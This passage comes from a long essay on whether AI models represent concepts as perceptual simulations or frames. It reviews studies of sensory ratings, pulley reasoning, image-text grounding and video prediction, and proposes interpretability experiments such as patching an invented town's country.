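| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |

GPT-4 improved more over GPT-3.5 on scales that were more closely related to vision in the human ratings (a correlation of 0.77). Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images helped. That is plausible, but the two models also differed in other ways, about which OpenAI had published little. The improvement on the ease-of-imagining scale seems too large for images to explain fully, because text contains plenty of information about which things are easy to picture. GPT-3.5 may have been bad at following the instructions for that scale.

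The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), kept the main conclusion. According to a summary by Hong Kong Polytechnic University, the models matched people least closely on movement, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which had been trained on images, came closer than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had not.

Some of the gap seems to come from how models turn what they know into ratings. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, another study found that fine-tuning models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their other sensory and motor ratings. Such fine-tuning provides no sensory experience. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* found that newer models track human sensory ratings more closely, though still less closely than they track human ratings of other word properties.

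Even perfect agreement with human ratings would not reveal the format of the model's knowledge. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with individual people about touch and taste as well as people agreed with each other, although it has no sense of touch or taste. A person may rate "kick" by simulating a leg movement, while a model can reach a similar rating from what people write about kicking.

### How vividness varies

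Ranjan and Odegaard (2025), in *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, looked for a subtler pattern using two questionnaires that ask people to rate how vividly they imagine things. One has 32 visual items grouped into eight scenes, such as a rising sun and a railway station. The other has 21 items, three each for sight, sound, smell, taste, touch, bodily sensation and emotion.

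Researchers used 2,743 questionnaires completed in Florida, Poland and London to find which ratings rise and fall together from person to person. They linked two items if their ratings were still related after accounting for all the other items, then looked for clusters of linked items. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the clusters in different human groups agreed at 0.87–1.0 for the questionnaire on the senses and 0.27–0.40 for the one on scenes.

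Ranjan and Odegaard then had six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families fill in the questionnaires as simulated people. Most of the resulting networks had just one cluster, so they scored 0 for agreement with the human clusters. The models also disagreed with people about which items were most strongly connected to the rest. On one measure of this, the typical correlation between models and people was 0.13 for scenes and 0.09 for the senses, compared with 0.66 and 0.76 between human groups. Some models did better when they could see their earlier answers. The best agreement with human clusters was then 0.54 for the senses and 0.30 for scenes. The scene score is within the human range.

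Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that the human pattern reflects memories built up through bodily experience, which training on language does not reproduce. There is a simpler possible explanation, because the clusters depend on differences between respondents. Roughly,

rating = person's general vividness + person's vividness for that sense + noise

Items about smell form a cluster only if some people imagine smells better than they imagine other things. The researchers gave each simulated person a short personal description and, in four of five conditions, an overall level of imagery, from none to extremely vivid. These levels strongly affected overall scores, with average totals on the scenes questionnaire running from 43 to 141 on a scale of 32 to 160. But they would not make a simulated person good at imagining smells but bad at imagining sounds. The study shows that the models failed to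 reproduce how imagery varies across people, though it is much weaker evidence about how a model represents any particular smell.

### Three tests with pulleys

Pulley problems test simulation more directly, because people often work out what a pulley system will do by mentally animating its parts in sequence. The important quantity is the system's mechanical advantage, which is 2 if a person needs only half the force to lift the weight but must pull the rope twice as far. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) tested models on diagrams written in TikZ, a language for drawing pictures. The models received the code that specified where to draw each rope, pulley and weight, but not the pictures themselves.

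The first study used 810 diagrams of pulley systems with a mechanical advantage from 1 to 5. Some systems had extra pulleys that only redirected the rope, so counting the pulleys didn't always give the answer. Four models estimated each system's mechanical advantage five times and were right in 23–26% of cases, only slightly better than the 20% expected by chance. But their estimates tended to rise with the true value, and they mostly ignored irrelevant details such as rope thickness and ceiling height.

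The number of pulleys predicted the estimates best. When that number and the other features of the diagram were held fixed, a higher true mechanical advantage reliably raised only GPT-4o's estimates, and the number of pulleys still influenced those more than three times as much. Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models mostly relied on counting pulleys, a heuristic that works fairly well because systems with more pulleys tend to have a higher mechanical advantage.

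In the second study, the models couldn't find the answer by counting parts, because each working system appeared beside a fake one with the same number of parts in random positions. The models had to say which system had the greater mechanical advantage. They were right 81% of the time, with an average F1 of 0.8 (F1 is an accuracy measure that combines two kinds of error and has a maximum of 1). However, their explanations were often wrong. For example, GPT-4 chose the correct system but said it had more pulleys and a longer rope. Both systems had three pulleys, and rope length doesn't affect mechanical advantage.

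In the third study, the fake systems looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. Accuracy fell to 51%. F1 was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for Claude 3 Opus, the only two models tested. GPT-4o's accuracy of 55% was slightly above chance. But a model that understood even some of the systems should have judged those correctly whether they were on the left or the right, and neither model showed that consistency.

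| Study | What the models could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the mechanical advantage | Number of pulleys | 23–26% correct (chance is 20%) |
| Working or jumbled system | General layout | 81% correct (chance is 50%) |
| Working or useless system, both connected | How force reaches the weight | 51% correct (chance is 50%) |

These models detected whether a system looked orderly but apparently did not trace how force passed through it. They date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than today's models, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. The task also has two difficult parts. Before reasoning about force, a model has to work out which rope touches which pulley from lists of coordinates, a step for which most people would probably want to draw a picture.

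Success wouldn't show that a model uses perceptual representations either. A person can find the mechanical advantage of a simple pulley system by counting the stretches of rope that support the weight, without imagining any movement. The third study is a good test of whether a model represents the connections between parts, but a model could pass it with just a list of those connections.

### From a sentence to an implied shape

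*Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) also uses the nail task, but with networks trained on both words and images. It mainly tests ImageBind, which has separate encoders for text, images and sound. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and training brings the vectors for matching inputs, such as a photograph and its caption, close together. If the sentence about the wall evokes a horizontal nail, its vector should be closer to the vector for a picture of a horizontal nail than to the vector for a picture of a vertical one.

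Jones and colleagues compared each sentence with two pictures or sounds. To find the source of any failures, they then compared the sentences, and the pictures or sounds, with explicit descriptions such as "The nail was horizontal".

| Implied feature | Sentence with picture or sound | Sentence with explicit description | Picture or sound with explicit description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (an eagle in its nest or in the sky) | Matched | Matched | Matched |
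| Colour (coffee with or without milk) | Matched | No clear effect | Matched |
| Orientation (a bat held high or swung) | No clear effect | No clear effect | Matched |
| Size (a bottle nearby or further away) | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Volume (a baby nearby or down the hall) | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

ImageBind could therefore tell a horizontal bat from a vertical one in a picture, but didn't infer the orientation from the sentence. It may have failed on size and volume because they depend on where the observer is and are rarely needed to match photographs to captions. In *Multimodal Language Models Show Evidence of Embodied Simulation*, Jones and Trott (2024) likewise found that models were sensitive to implied shape. For example, a sentence about an egg in a skillet was closer to a picture of a fried egg than to one of an egg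 in its shell. Their results for colour and orientation were mixed.

Jones and colleagues compared GPT-2's vectors for sentences and explicit descriptions, and found no effect for any feature. GPT-2 trained only on text, so they take this as a sign that images help, but the difference between GPT-2 and ImageBind was not statistically significant. GPT-2 is also a small model from 2019, and a much larger language model could presumably identify which way the nail points.

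ImageBind's match effect doesn't show that it simulates the eagle's outstretched wings, because its image encoder plays no part in processing the sentence. The text encoder produces a vector by itself, and researchers compare that vector with a picture only afterwards. The network can therefore produce the same kind of match effect that psychologists treat as evidence of simulation, without reusing its visual system. This supports Mahon and Caramazza's point that the match effect is not enough to show reuse. It doesn't show that they are right about people, and ImageBind didn't fully account for the human results. In the data that Jones and colleagues reanalysed, people were about 47 milliseconds slower when the picture didn't match, and most of this difference remained after accounting for ImageBind's similarity scores.

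A network that processes words and images in the same layers has more opportunity to reuse perceptual representations when it processes language. Jones and colleagues found that one such network, ViLT, predicted people's responses to implied shape better than CLIP, which has separate encoders, although ViLT was trained on far less data. This fits the idea that people combine words and perception closely, but it doesn't show which features the network uses.

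The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to both words and pictures, and intervening on it changed what the model wrote. But the feature could be abstract rather than visual. Barsalou discusses the same ambiguity in brain imaging, where some researchers infer that an area holds amodal symbols because it responds to both the word "dog" and a picture of a dog. He points out that the word might instead activate visual information about how dogs move. To settle the question for Claude, researchers would need to know whether the shared features carry visual details, such as the bridge's shape from a particular angle, and whether the model's answers about the bridge's appearance depend on those details.

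### Drawing the next moment

Image generators can draw what they predict, which makes their predictions easier to inspect. In *Chain-of-Time*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave two models, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro, five frames from the first two seconds of a scene and asked for a picture of it two seconds later. The models either drew this picture directly or first drew one or three intermediate moments, using each picture as input for the next. The scenes included bouncing balls, pendulums, collisions and pulleys.

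More intermediate pictures generally made the final prediction more accurate in seven of the eight types of scene compared. Errors grew slowly from one picture to the next. In Wang and colleagues' example of a system with two fixed and two movable pulleys, the predicted motion of a ball closely followed the real video. This task was probably easier than the one in Robertson and Wolff's third study, because the model had already seen two seconds of movement and could continue the ball's path without working out how the ropes transfer force.

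Wang and colleagues describe the process with a theory of how people simulate physical events. Leaving out the noise that it includes at every stage, the theory has three steps:

X(t) = φ(I(t))

X(t + 1) = τ(X(t))

I(t + 1) = φ⁻¹(X(t + 1))

The function φ turns an image I into a physical state X, such as the positions and speeds of the objects. The function τ computes the next state, and φ⁻¹ turns that state back into an image. The last step is optional, because a person may be able to tell where a ball will land without picturing it there.

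When a model reads back its own drawing, it uses its visual system to process a scene that hasn't happened. This is close to what Barsalou describes, although the imagined scene is in a picture outside the network, and the prompt told the model to draw it. The benefit could also come from taking smaller steps, as when a language model writes down the order of the cups after each swap. However, Wang and colleagues found that intermediate pictures worked better than a method that combined written reasoning with choosing among several direct predictions, which suggests that the pictures themselves may help. A stricter comparison would have the model write down each object's position and speed at the same intervals. If that worked equally well, the benefit would not come from the visual format.

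### Physical expectations and concepts of objects

Other research tests whether a network's predictions favor physically possible events. In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta borrowed a method from studies of infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events, such as an object vanishing while hidden behind a screen. They showed pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, to V-JEPA, a network trained to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos, and measured its prediction errors. On one benchmark, the errors were larger for the impossible video in 98% of pairs. Networks that predicted pixels did much worse, and V-JEPA was less accurate on events where objects interact, such as collisions.

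V-JEPA predicts the vectors that its own encoder would produce for the missing part of a video, rather than the pixels, so its predictions have the same format as its representations of what it is shown. In this respect, it is closer to Barsalou's theory than any of the language models discussed here, though its designers chose that format. Its predictions also depend on video of the scene, whereas a person can simulate a falling glass after reading the word "glass".

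In 2023, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes could read an object's position and the depth of a scene from the activations of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on images without depth measurements. When they changed an object's represented position, its position in the finished picture changed too. The network had therefore learned something about the scene's layout and used it to generate the picture. The layout was for a single picture, though, and didn't include what the objects weigh or what would happen if they fell.

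A realistic video is poor evidence of physical knowledge. In 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues compared generated videos with recordings of real experiments and found that the realism of a model's videos was unrelated to how well they followed physics. The models they tested are now old, but the distinction still applies to better ones. A model could learn how falling glasses usually look and produce a perfect video of one shattering without representing fragility as a property that other objects can have.

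A reusable concept of a glass should also work in less familiar cases. If the prompt says that the glass is made of rubber, the model should make it bounce and infer that it needs less padding in a removal van. Similarly, suppose a model is given a still picture of two identical balls hanging from a rope over a pulley. If it has a usable concept of weight, it should make the left ball sink when the prompt says that this ball is lead and the other is hollow plastic, and rise when the prompt swaps the materials. Wang and colleagues measured where objects went, but the frames had already shown how the objects were moving, so a model could do well without using their weights.

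## Tests that would separate frames and simulators from rival accounts

A model that predicts a rubber glass will bounce may have a usable concept of a glass, or it may have learned only that rubber things bounce. An experiment can separate such explanations only if they predict different results. The table compares frames with three of the rival accounts from the example of Ana's truck. "Separate associations" means that each attribute is linked to the name of the thing but not to the other attributes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, contains an exact version of this account for cities. It treats country, continent and language as independent variables, so changing one affects only the answers to questions about that attribute.

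| Experiment | Frame with simulations | Separate associations | Heuristics | Retrieval on demand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one attribute inside the network | Linked attributes shift too | Only that attribute shifts | Answers still follow cue words | Answers still follow the text | Run on cities, but not to test frames |
| Use one structure in several tasks | One edit works in all of them | Each task needs its own edit | The edit works where the same cues appear | The edit works if the tasks look up the same passage | Run on programming tasks |
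| Change which attributes matter | Irrelevant ones stay inactive | The strongest associations always appear | Active attributes depend on cue words | Nothing appears before the question | New proposal |
| Damage the structure | Failures cover one kind of thing | Failures affect scattered facts | Failures follow a cue across many kinds | All questions about earlier text suffer | Run on small networks, but not on a frame |
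| Combine familiar values in new ways | Works unless a constraint forbids it | Familiar values return | Fails when cues conflict | Works if the text states every value | Run on images |
| Add steps to an imagined event | Computation grows | No growth | No growth | Grows if each step needs a look-up | New proposal |

A network may combine several of these mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of many sports, while the name raises the score of basketball and lowers the others. They also cite research in which a model had a circuit that correctly followed the logical form of arguments, but cues from the subject matter overrode it. Finding a heuristic therefore doesn't rule out a frame, and these experiments are better at measuring how much each mechanism contributes than at showing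 that only one is at work.

### Unit tests for concepts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, adapted the software unit test, which checks one small part of a program at a time, to concepts. They took their criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts combine like symbols, but the tests involve slots and new combinations, so they also suit frames.

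Lovering and Pavlick generated pictures in 18 classes with nonsense names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. For example, a "dax" was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They tested five image networks, three of them pretrained.

The networks did well on three of the four tests. When pictures differed only in the attributes that define the classes, the networks named about 98% of them correctly. Probes trained to detect an attribute from only two or three classes were still right about 75% of the time on unseen classes, where chance is 33% or 50%. When Lovering and Pavlick erased one attribute from the activations, the other two mostly stayed readable.

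All five networks failed the test of causation. Erasing the layout should leave a network unable to distinguish two classes that differ only in layout, but accuracy stayed far above chance. The probes had found slots that the networks did not depend on to name pictures, much like the vehicle size in the garage network. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may represent "dax" as a whole alongside its parts. They could not rule out a fault in their method, which erased only the most prominent direction for each attribute. Erasing more directions also damaged the other attributes.

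Later studies often replace a value instead of erasing it. This makes the prediction more specific, because the system should now use the name for a vertical arrangement.

### Changing one attribute

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a large test of this kind. Their data include 3,552 cities with six attributes each. For every attribute, they looked for a subspace at the last token of the city's name in Llama 2 7B. Patching the continent from Tokyo into Paris should change the answer to "Paris is in the continent of" from Europe to Asia, but people in Paris should still speak French. They scored each method by

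½ × (share of intended changes that happen + share of other answers that stay the same)

The best method scored 60.1% on entities left out of training and 65.6% on new prompts, averaged over cities and four other types of entity. Replacing the whole vector scored about 40%. Although the best method was trained with a penalty for side effects, it could not change a city's country without also affecting its language. It could separate language from continent.

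*RAVEL* counts such side effects as failures, although a frame predicts some of them, since a city that moved to another country would probably change its language. But Huang and colleagues also failed to separate latitude from longitude, facts that are much less closely related. That failure looks more like overlapping storage than a constraint, and the same could be true of country and language. Researchers still use this design, as when *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) isolates a city's language from five other attributes.

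*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested whether changing one fact inside a model also changes the facts that follow from it. Models that process both images and text received an image of a national flag and a question about the country's capital, such as what its airport code is. In 40 such cases, changing the model's internal representation of the country could redirect the final answer, and changing the capital as well gave more control. The first change therefore spread to later facts, but not reliably. Two separate associations, from country to capital and from capital to airport, would explain this result as well as a frame would.

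### Shared structure and damage

If several tasks use one stored structure, an edit to the model's activations derived from one task should also work in the others. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) tests this with programming tasks. The edit is the difference between a model's activations for two functions in the same language, which cancels out the effect of the language. In the strictest version, the researchers derive the edit only from languages other than the one they apply it to. Another test starts from a prompt that specifies neither the function nor the language, and adds one edit for the function and another for the language.

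The same method could test a frame for vehicles. An experimenter could use only questions about what a vehicle can carry to find an edit that changes an open cargo bed to a closed one. If the model has a frame, the edit should also change its advice about parking in the rain and its estimate of theft risk.

Damage tests are most informative when researchers also disable everything except the suspected structure. Beckmann and Queloz describe a small network that learned addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to zero after 112, so 55 + 71 = 13. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and later developed a circuit that adds numbers by rotating around a circle. Disabling the circuit showed what the network could do from memory alone, and disabling the rest showed what the circuit could do.

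If a network has a vehicle frame, damaging it should impair answers about cargo, seating and price for all vehicles, including invented ones, but leave answers about houses intact. The closest existing case is the goal compass in the taxi network. Removing it impaired navigation but not the ability to make legal moves, so the damage separated two abilities rather than two kinds of thing, such as vehicles and houses.

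### Irrelevant attributes and longer simulations

Barsalou expects only part of a frame to become active at a time. To test this, an experimenter could compare "To see whether the piano would fit, Ana measured the pickup truck" with "To hear the news, Ana got into the pickup truck". After the first sentence, the size of the cargo bed should be easier to read from the activations than the radio, and the reverse should hold after the second. The measurements should include tokens after "truck", because models usually retrieve facts about a thing while processing its name, before those facts are needed. If information about the radio is equally active in both cases and affects later answers equally, the model has retrieved a bundle of associations rather than built a simulation for the situation.

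The step-count test has a precedent in a 1971 psychology experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, who found that people took longer to match two drawings of an object the further they would have had to rotate one to fit the other. A network with fixed depth can't take longer over a single token, but researchers can find the earliest layer at which the answer is readable and affects the output. Suppose they give the network a text listing where the signpost in each of 20 villages points, and ask where a walker will be after following k signposts. The text is the same length for every k. The number of layers needed for step-by-step simulation should grow in proportion to k, while the parallel method for tracking swapped cups would need only about log₂ k rounds.

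The number of steps has to come at the end of the text, or the network could update the walker's position as it reads. The taxi network does a similar kind of updating from its earlier position estimates, and Beckmann and colleagues found that erasing the earlier moves did not make its current position harder to read. Such a network can simulate a long ride without more layers for each additional move. The signpost test also can't separate simulation from repeated retrieval, since each step requires another look at the list. To separate the two, the text would have to give a general rule for the walker's movements instead.

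### One test in full: a town called Velmar

The side effects in *RAVEL* could come from links between attributes or from overlapping storage. A new test could separate these by changing one attribute after the model has already filled in the others. The concept is a town, and the example is one that the model can't have read about:

"Velmar is a town in Japan with 40,000 people. On Monday, Marco arrived in Velmar."

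A second text is identical except that it says "Italy" instead of "Japan". Each run ends with one of five questions. Moving the town to Italy should change the answers about its currency (yen to euros), the language of its street signs (Japanese to Italian), and the side of the road on which people drive (left to right). It should not change the answers about the town's population or the day Marco arrives.

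The experimenter records the residual stream at every layer, from the second "Velmar" to the last token before the question, then uses linear probes trained on other invented towns to decode the country, currency, language and driving side. Some of the training towns have to be exceptions, such as a Japanese town whose shops accept only dollars, because otherwise the currency probe might be decoding the country instead.

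The experimenter then finds a subspace for the country, using texts with similar exceptions, and a layer L where the currency probe can already read "yen". At that layer, the experimenter patches the country from the Italian text into the Japanese one. The choice of layer matters because an earlier patch would lead to "euro" even if the model had only a simple association from Italy to euros. For each attribute and each later layer ℓ, the size of the shift is

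D(attribute, ℓ) = log odds of the Italian value over the Japanese value with the patch − the same log odds without it

D for the currency should be close to zero at layer L. If it isn't, the patch has copied the euro as well as the country. If the model uses a frame, D should then grow in later layers for currency, language and side of the road, as the model adjusts them to the new country.

If the country is deleted and not replaced, a frame with two-way links should let the yen and the Japanese street signs help to restore "Japan" in later layers, whereas separate associations would leave the country blank. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compares deletion alone, addition alone and full replacement in a similar experiment.

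The test needs several controls:

- A random change of the same size should have little effect.
- A second town in the same text, in Canada, should keep its dollars. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used a comparable check on Llama 3.1 8B. Its method scored 0.56 for making the intended change but also spoiled 21% of correct answers about a third concept, so small shifts in Velmar's currency would mean little.
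- The experimenter should patch single tokens and then all the tokens after the town's name together. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), probes identified a task with 100% accuracy, but changing one position never changed the task that the model carried out. Changing the output tokens of all the examples in the prompt at once succeeded in up to 96% of cases.
- Some texts should replace Marco with Kenji, to check whether the visitor's name affects the answers about the town.
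- Some texts should say that Velmar's shops accept only dollars. The patch should then change the language but not the currency.

| Result | Account it counts against |
|---|---|
| The country changes, but currency, language and side of the road do not | Frame |
| All three shift together after layer L, and the population stays the same | Separate associations |
| The answers follow the patched country whether the visitor is Marco or Kenji | Heuristics |
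| "Yen" is readable before the question, and the answers follow the patch although the text still says "Japan" | Retrieval on demand |

If the other attributes stay the same after a patch near the end of the network, there may have been too few layers left to adjust them. The experimenter should therefore repeat the patch at every layer from the one where "yen" first becomes readable. The model's answers alone can also mislead, because it could read "Italy" at Velmar and work out "euro" only when the question arrives. The separate-associations account fails only if the probes also show that the stored currency changed before the question.

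### Comparing networks and stages of training

A single network's score on such a test is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. Beckmann and colleagues turned their experiments on the taxi network into a set of mechanistic indicators, each of which measures one ability from the inside. They applied these to five networks and to 12 stages in the training of one of them. Four of those stages show how unevenly the abilities developed:

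| Training step | Full set of legal moves correct | Compass error (90° is chance) | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection predicted by street probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 39% | 32.9° | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| 3,000 | 98% | 20.5° | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 59.4% |
| 300,000 | 99% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 82.6% |

Comparing networks is just as useful. The two trained on shortest routes had poor maps, but each had a compass that could steer the taxi with a typical error of 23–26 degrees. Their failures on detours would not have revealed these compasses. Beckmann and colleagues also compared two networks of the same size, one of which was trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move. Street probes were right 94.8% of the time on that network and 81.9% on the other.

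Indicators can also mislead. Between training steps 30,000 and 300,000, the success rate on the test that inserts an intersection and a move fell from 59.3% to 32.2%, while results from the street probes improved. Beckmann and colleagues now treat success on this test as good evidence that a network represents streets, but don't treat failure as evidence that it doesn't.

Similar indicators for frames could measure slots, links, binding and reuse separately during training. If the model is learning separate associations, each link should appear once its own pair of facts has occurred often enough. If a frame is forming, many links should start to work at about the same time, including those for rarely mentioned towns. No one seems to have tracked a language model's training this way.

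### When associations behave like a frame

Even if the Velmar test favours a frame, associations that link country, currency and language in both directions could also explain the result. The room network of Rumelhart and colleagues had only links between pairs of descriptors, yet it produced slots, defaults and coordinated changes. A rich enough set of associations may therefore behave exactly like a frame, which is the hardest objection to all of these tests.

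Part of the answer is that links between pairs can't express every constraint. In a probabilistic version of the room network, each active unit adds a fixed amount to the log odds of unit i:

ln [ p(i on) / p(i off) ] = b(i) + Σ w(i,j) · a(j)

A driver at a toll booth can reach the window only if the steering wheel and the booth are on the same side. If all four combinations of sides are equally common, knowing one side doesn't help predict whether the driver can reach. Every pairwise weight is then zero, so the network can't represent the constraint, which a person with a frame for toll booths would find obvious. Adding hidden units for "both left" and "both right" solves this, and Rumelhart and colleagues accept that some computations need hidden units. But a separate unit for every combination soon becomes impractical, and a network that had to learn each combination separately would fail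 on most of those missing from its training data.

Two mechanisms that give the same answers may still respond differently to interventions. For example, a network that had memorised the sums of all 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers modulo 113 would give the same answers as one that used the rotating circle. But changing one memorised entry would alter one answer, while changing the circle's representation of 55 would predictably alter every sum that includes 55.

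Psychologists had a similar dispute about whether people store mental images as pictures or as abstract propositions. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour can't settle it, because a theory consists of a representation and a process that acts on it. If a function f converts every state of one theory into a state of the other, then the second theory can copy the first with the process

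new process(y) = f( old process( f⁻¹(y) ) )

In Anderson's theorem, one theory mimics another by converting its own state into the other's format, applying the other's process and converting the result back. Anderson thought that simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice of format, but that only decisive physiological data could establish it. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support this conclusion. One fallacy Hayes-Roth lists is the assumption that such a reversible conversion exists between rival theories. No such conversion exists between a frame and a list of familiar cases, because the frame has states for combinations that the list lacks.

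Researchers have the equivalent of complete physiological data for neural networks. A rival mechanism has to match a network's answers, its activations, the effects of interventions and the course of training, and it has to fit within the available layers. These constraints make it much harder for a rival to imitate a frame or simulator, provided that researchers limit how flexibly they match parts of a network to parts of a theory.

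In some cases, the associations will share slots, apply to unfamiliar things, adjust together and fail together. No experiment then distinguishes them from a frame, and "frame" is a name for how they are organised. Rumelhart and colleagues took this view of schemas. They considered the vocabulary of schemas an approximation to a description in terms of units and connections. The approximation is better where the connections are tighter, so a network can have a frame to a greater or lesser degree.

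One description can still be better than another if it predicts new results. Suppose researchers patch Velmar from Japan to Italy, then try to predict what will happen when they move it to Brazil. The frame is the more useful description if the constraints they found for Japan and Italy already predict the change to reais, Portuguese and driving on the right. If they first need to measure a new set of links for Brazil, calling the links a frame adds nothing.
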